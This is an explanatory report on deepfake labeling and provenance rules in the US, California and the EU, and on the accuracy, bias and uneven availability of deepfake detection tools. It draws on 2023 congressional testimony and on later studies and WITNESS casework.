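On 30 October 2023, nine days before the House hearing, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the Commerce Department to study ways to label synthetic content and track provenance. Connolly praised the order at the hearing. The department's National Institute of Standards and Technology published the resulting report in November 2024 and found no single technique that would solve the problem. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which left the report in place but removed the legal basis for the order's plan to have federal agencies label and authenticate their own content.

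Congress has passed no general law on the subject. The AI Labeling Act, which Schatz and the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy introduced in July 2023, would have required a visible notice on AI-generated content, plus metadata naming the tool and the time of creation. It did not require the user's name, which fits Gregory's first condition. But it would have required the disclosure to be permanent where feasible, and Gregory told Schatz that permanence becomes complicated when a file mixes real and synthetic material. The bill expired at the end of that Congress.

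Cantwell said at the Senate hearing that she planned to introduce legislation on deepfakes. In July 2024, she, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich introduced the COPIED Act, and they reintroduced it in 2025. The bill would require federal standards for provenance and watermarking, and would make AI toolmakers let users attach provenance information. It would also prohibit platforms from removing that information and developers from training AI on protected work without consent. Leaving the choice to users is close to what Gregory wanted for real media, but it is weaker than his proposal for AI-generated media because a scammer can choose not to attach the information.

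### California and the European Union

Gregory told Blackburn that the United States had a chance to lead on labeling with a standard that respected privacy, but California and the EU have moved faster than Congress.

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 covers companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must offer a visible label and embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. They must also provide a free tool that reads the disclosure without revealing personal provenance data. The law fits well with Gregory's distinction between how media was made and who made it.

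A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties, starting in 2027, for large platforms and sites that host AI models. Platforms must show provenance data and may not knowingly remove it. Hosting sites may not knowingly offer generators that lack the required disclosures, a rule that resembles the one Gregory suggested to Hickenlooper for open-source models.

The amendment departs from Gregory's conditions on cameras. He wanted people to switch provenance on for real footage, but from 2028 new phones and cameras must embed a disclosure by default, which users can switch off. Google's Pixel 10 phones have already attached Content Credentials to photos by default since 2025. Google uses each signing key only once so that nobody can use the signatures to link two photos to the same phone. This protects privacy rather well, but attaching credentials by default still makes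 a photo without them look more unusual.

The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of content. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, explains that Article 50 divides duties between companies that provide AI systems and those that deploy them. Providers must add machine-readable marks to synthetic text, images, video and audio. Deployers must clearly disclose deepfakes, with lighter rules for obvious satire and art.

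These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews's *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* reports that the EU gave generators already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, a deadline that has now passed. The amendments that granted this extension also ban nudifying apps, since labels would do little to help the victims. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that companies do not have to mark content that was in circulation before August, although the European Commission recommends it where feasible.

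The Act meets Gregory's main conditions because it does not require disclosure of the maker's identity and imposes no requirements on real footage. But it compels more disclosure than he had asked for. In September 2023 he wrote that the law could require AI disclosure in "certain cases", and by November he had narrowed this to "certain very specific cases". The EU requires marks on most synthetic output, with an exception for routine editing. However, people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes have no duty to disclose a deepfake. In the example of the march, the company behind the voice generator would have to mark the sound, but the friend could post the video without a label.

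### Whether platforms and viewers use the information

Platforms labeled AI-made media poorly before these duties began. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The same month, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that several platforms had correctly labeled about 30% of 516 test posts of AI-generated content. These tests don't measure compliance since August 2026, but they show how little voluntary promises had achieved, including those of C2PA members.

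Viewers do not always act on a label, even when they believe it. In three experiments that Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky published in 2026, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. A warning that the video was fake reduced its influence, but many people who believed the warning still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found in 2025 that labeling written policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, even though nearly everyone believed the label. The deepfake result is more worrying because a fake confession is no evidence of guilt, while a reader may reasonably accept a good argument written by a machine.

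Credentials can also make people doubt honest media. In a 2023 University of Washington study, which Ibrahim recommended to senators as a starting point, provenance information often helped people doubt deceptive images and video. But when the information was incomplete or invalid, some participants stopped believing honest content too. Gregory had worried about footage with no credentials. The study suggests that damaged credentials, which careless editing can easily produce, may do similar harm.

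## Access to deepfake detection

Gregory's third recommendation concerned detection, because provenance information can't help when a clip has none. In his testimony to the House Oversight Committee, he wrote that detection was also necessary when someone had used "counter-forensics", which means hiding the traces that analysts look for. He asked Congress to fund research to improve detection in general and make it available to journalists, human rights defenders and election officials.

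### Why viewers can't do it themselves

Gregory told senators that people often asked him for tips on spotting deepfakes, such as counting fingers, and that he discouraged them because such tips soon stop working. This had already happened with blinking. Early face swaps rarely blinked because their training photos mostly showed people with open eyes, but developers soon fixed this after researchers pointed it out in 2018.

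He cited a finding on cloned voices that people catch 73% of fake speech. It came from *Warning* (2023), in which Mai, Bray and colleagues played genuine and AI-generated speech to 529 people and asked them to identify the fakes. Listeners did equally well in English and Mandarin. Hearing examples of fake speech improved the results only slightly, so training the public may not help much. The listeners also knew that some clips were fake, while someone who gets a call from a supposed relative in trouble has no such warning. The 73% figure therefore probably overstates how often people would catch even 2023's cloned voices in real life.

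In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 2,215 people. Participants found fake political speeches harder to recognize when they used a state-of-the-art synthetic voice than when they used a voice actor.

Giving everyone a detector has its own risks. Gregory wrote that public use of tools found online had increased doubt about real footage. He cited, among other sources, his own 2021 *WIRED* article about a video from Myanmar in which a detained politician accused Aung San Suu Kyi of taking bribes. People ran the video through an online detector, which labelled it a deepfake, and shared the result. Forensic experts thought it was more likely to be real footage of a forced confession, which would be a good reason to distrust the accusation even if the video was not a deepfake.

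### How detectors work and how often they are right

Most automatic detectors are machine learning models trained on large collections of real and generated media. They pick up statistical patterns that people would miss in the texture of an image or the frequencies of a voice. Analysts also look for physical inconsistencies, such as shadows that point the wrong way, and for the faint noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves in its pictures. For a well-known person, they can build a model of how that person speaks or moves and compare the suspicious clip with it. Doermann told Mace that a partial image search could help with sexual deepfakes, because the original video often exists and only the face is new, but that this was difficult to do at scale.

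All of these methods can fail. A model trained on one generator's output may miss another's, and compression can erase the patterns the model relies on. Gregory added that many tools need an expert to interpret the results. He wrote that even combining several techniques in the best conditions was unlikely to exceed 85 to 90% accuracy. When Burlison asked whether AI could recognize a deepfake, Doermann answered "85 percent maybe". According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, he added that every time researchers release a detector, adversaries can use AI to hide the evidence it looks for.

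Neither man said how many of the items would be fake, but this makes a great difference to how far anyone should trust a warning. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a platform checks 1,000,000 items, that 1% of them are fake, and that its tool is equally accurate on real and fake media:

| | Tool is right 90% of the time | Tool is right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes it flags, out of 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 |
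| Genuine items it flags, out of 990,000 | 99,000 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 8% | About 91% |

With the 90% tool, the platform would wrongly flag eleven genuine items for every fake it caught. Doermann told Burlison that even 99.9% accuracy would make false alarms "almost prohibitive" at the scale of the major services. If the platform checked a billion items, the 99.9% tool would wrongly flag 990,000 of them. If only one item in a thousand were fake, half of its flags would be wrong.

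A detection tool's warnings are much more reliable when a journalist checks a single clip that already looks suspicious than when the tool scans a whole platform. If half of such suspicious clips are fake, nine out of ten warnings from a tool that is 90% accurate are correct. A warning is then a good reason to have a specialist check the result, though not enough to accuse someone in print. So Gregory could consistently doubt that detection would work across a whole platform and still want newsrooms to have it.

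Doermann (2023) was more pessimistic in *Statement for the Record*, describing detection as a race that, when it comes to the harm, "we will likely never win". He told the subcommittee that finding and removing fakes was no longer a solution by itself, but he wanted support for research to continue.

Detectors also work better on some faces than others. *Testimony of Spencer Overton* (Overton, 2023) cites a University of Southern California study of three popular detectors, in which error rates differed by up to 10.7% depending on race and gender. The detectors were 1.5 to 3 times more likely to mistake a genuine face for a fake when it was an Asian or African woman's than when it was a white man's. The testimony also cites an audit which found that for every 1,000 deepfakes a system caught with white faces, it could be expected to catch 821 with Black faces and 694 with South Asian faces.

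Both kinds of error could therefore harm a Black woman, since a detector is more likely to discredit a real video of her and more likely to miss a fake one. Overton attributed much of the problem to training data that included too few people of color, which developers can correct. The studies date from 2021 and 2022, so the gaps may have changed since.

### The detection equity gap

Gregory objected to unequal access to skills as much as to software. Late in the Senate hearing, Cantwell asked how countries might work together on deepfakes. According to the Senate Commerce Committee record, Gregory answered that local journalists and civil society groups lacked the skills and resources to identify them. He said WITNESS very frequently saw people claim that real content was AI-generated, while others were unable to prove that it was real. He suggested that the US government support fellowships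 and other ways of sharing expertise.

Cantwell asked what that would involve. Gregory said that DARPA and others should make the tools they build accessible and relevant to journalists, and that existing programs could teach the skills. He had already told her that research money should go to institutions besides DARPA. She called it "a very interesting question" but made no commitment on tools or training, and soon turned to the finances of local news and the advertising revenue she thought large technology companies were taking from newspapers. Gregory suggested that AI companies might pay news organizations for the content they train on, but said he didn't know whether this would be viable. Cantwell's concern about newspapers' finances was relevant, since a paper that can't afford reporters won't hire a forensic analyst.

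Krishnan proposed a standing team for AI like the computer emergency response teams that deal with cyberattacks. He said it could track deepfakes across countries even if their makers ignored standards such as C2PA. This would centralize expertise, while Gregory wanted it closer to the people who need it. A central team could also reach those people if it accepted cases from small newsrooms, but neither man discussed this.

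Fischler (2023), in *Congress starts trying to figure out how to set AI ‘rules’*, reported that Gregory was concerned journalists might lack "digital literacy". That phrase was Strayer's, and it gives the wrong idea of the problem. Gregory was talking about journalists who may know that a clip could be fake but have no good way to test it.

Gregory told Luján that many detection tools work less well in less dominant languages than in English. A reporter covering an election in one of those languages may have a worse tool as well as less money for verification.

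There is also a good argument against making detectors available to everyone, which Gregory acknowledged in his written answer to Hickenlooper. People who make fakes could test their work against a detector until it passes. He recommended releasing detection tools in stages. Somebody would then have to decide who gets them first, and an established newspaper would qualify much more easily than a freelancer working under a hostile government. Gregory did not explain how to avoid reproducing the gap in access this way.

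### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

WITNESS's own solution is the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which it began to pilot in March 2023. The Force connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders with specialists in media forensics. When someone sends WITNESS a suspicious recording, WITNESS passes it to the specialists, who analyze it and report back. WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, a form for people who want to join, says that the Force takes some of the most difficult cases and that its members use their independent judgment. Gregory told Luján that the Force had recently handled cases in Spanish, Arabic and Russian, and that a number of its cases involved audio.

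WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* lists one of the best-known cases, which came from Nilesh Christopher, a reporter for the technology publication *Rest of World*. In April 2023, the leader of the opposition BJP in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu released two recordings of a man who sounded like Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, the state's finance minister. In one, the speaker accused members of his own party of illegally amassing about $3.6 billion. In the other, he criticized his party and praised the BJP. Thiaga Rajan said the recordings were fabricated.

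Christopher brought both clips to the Force. In a TED talk later that year, Gregory said the experts used almost an hour of samples to build a model of the minister's real voice. They could not rule out tampering in the corruption clip, which was noisy, but they concluded the other clip was authentic. *Rest of World* published the results in July, more than two months after the recordings came out. By then, Thiaga Rajan had moved to another ministry. Gregory was referring to this sort of delay when he told Congress that malicious actors could easily exploit the time between an analysis and the public's understanding of it.

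The minister's denial is an example of the liar's dividend, which Gregory told the House was the most common problem in WITNESS's casework. Two months earlier, he had told the Senate only that it was "highly prevalent". He described two more disputed recordings in his TED talk. Experts found that one from Sudan was almost certainly authentic, but they couldn't reach a conclusion about one from West Africa because of background noise.

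In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work. Politicians gained support by calling a true scandal misinformation if people had read about the scandal, but not if they had seen it on video. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers collected their data before convincing AI video was common, and they did not test audio, which the Force handled in Tamil Nadu.

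Like Gregory, Overton worried that the burden of proof might shift to people with genuine footage, such as videos of police violence. He quoted the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, who argued that this would most harm people society is already less likely to believe.

The Force has since worked on more elections. WITNESS connected local journalists with it during Ghana's 2024 campaign. According to WITNESS's *News and Events*, the first regional version brought together Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts ahead of the country's October 2026 elections. But WITNESS says on its form that expansion depends on its own resources and its partners' capacity. Specialists are scarce, so the Force can check only a small fraction of what people share.

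### Detectors tested on real cases

The best test of Gregory's 85 to 90% ceiling is Deepfake-Eval-2024, which Nuria Alexandra Chandra and colleagues published in 2025. The dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated online in 2024, and covers 52 languages. On a standard measure of how well a tool separates real from fake, open-source detectors scored 45 to 50% lower on this material than on older research collections.

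Commercial tools did better, and the best were right about 78% of the time on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio, but still fell short of human forensic analysts. Gregory's ceiling was therefore about right for audio and too optimistic for video and images. Companies have updated their detectors since then, but generators have also improved a lot.

WITNESS reports similar results from its own cases. In 36% of those it analyzed, some of the most advanced tools failed to provide reliable results, for reasons such as heavy compression or a lack of representative training data. This figure includes cases that the tools could not solve at all, so it is not an error rate. The tools might also do better on an ordinary selection, since the Force seeks out difficult cases, but those are the cases journalists most need help with.

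The figure comes from WITNESS's report on its TRIED benchmark, short for "Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection". TRIED is a checklist, whereas most AI benchmarks are sets of test questions or files that produce a score. It covers whether a tool explains its results, treats different groups fairly, suits local languages and conditions, and is accessible to the people who need it. These criteria address much the same faults that Gregory and Overton described in 2023. The checklist is a sensible guide for developers, but a newsroom choosing between two tools would still need test results like those from Deepfake-Eval-2024.

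New generators keep adding to the work of detection. The first lesson in Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, which draws on the Force's cases from that year, is that long, hyper-realistic videos are outpacing detection. Some of the fakes in circulation were about the 2025 war between Iran and Israel, when people needed answers within hours.

### Federal money for detection

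The government was already paying for detection research when Gregory testified. A 2020 law had directed the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support work on manipulated media, and DARPA had launched Semantic Forensics to follow the program that Doermann started. At the House hearing, nine days before a possible government shutdown, Connolly called DARPA and NSF funding critical and urged his colleagues to pass a long-term budget.

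In March 2024, as DARPA's Semantic Forensics program neared its end, the agency opened a public catalog of the program's tools and announced an open research challenge to improve detection. This is part of what Gregory wanted, though a catalog of research software is more useful to developers than to local reporters.

Other support has shrunk. In April 2025, the NSF said it would no longer fund research to combat misinformation if the research could be used to infringe on protected speech, and it canceled hundreds of grants in this and other fields. Researchers often study deepfake detection and misinformation together, though judging whether AI made a recording is different from judging whether a statement is true. That year the Trump administration also closed the US Agency for International Development, which had been a major funder of independent media abroad and therefore of the kind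 of training Gregory had discussed with Cantwell.

The administration has shown more interest in detection for the courts. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST consider turning its deepfake evaluation program, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. Judges need reliable evidence, and journalists might benefit from better testing too. But a reporter may have to decide about a leaked recording the same day and can't wait months for an expert's report, as a court can.
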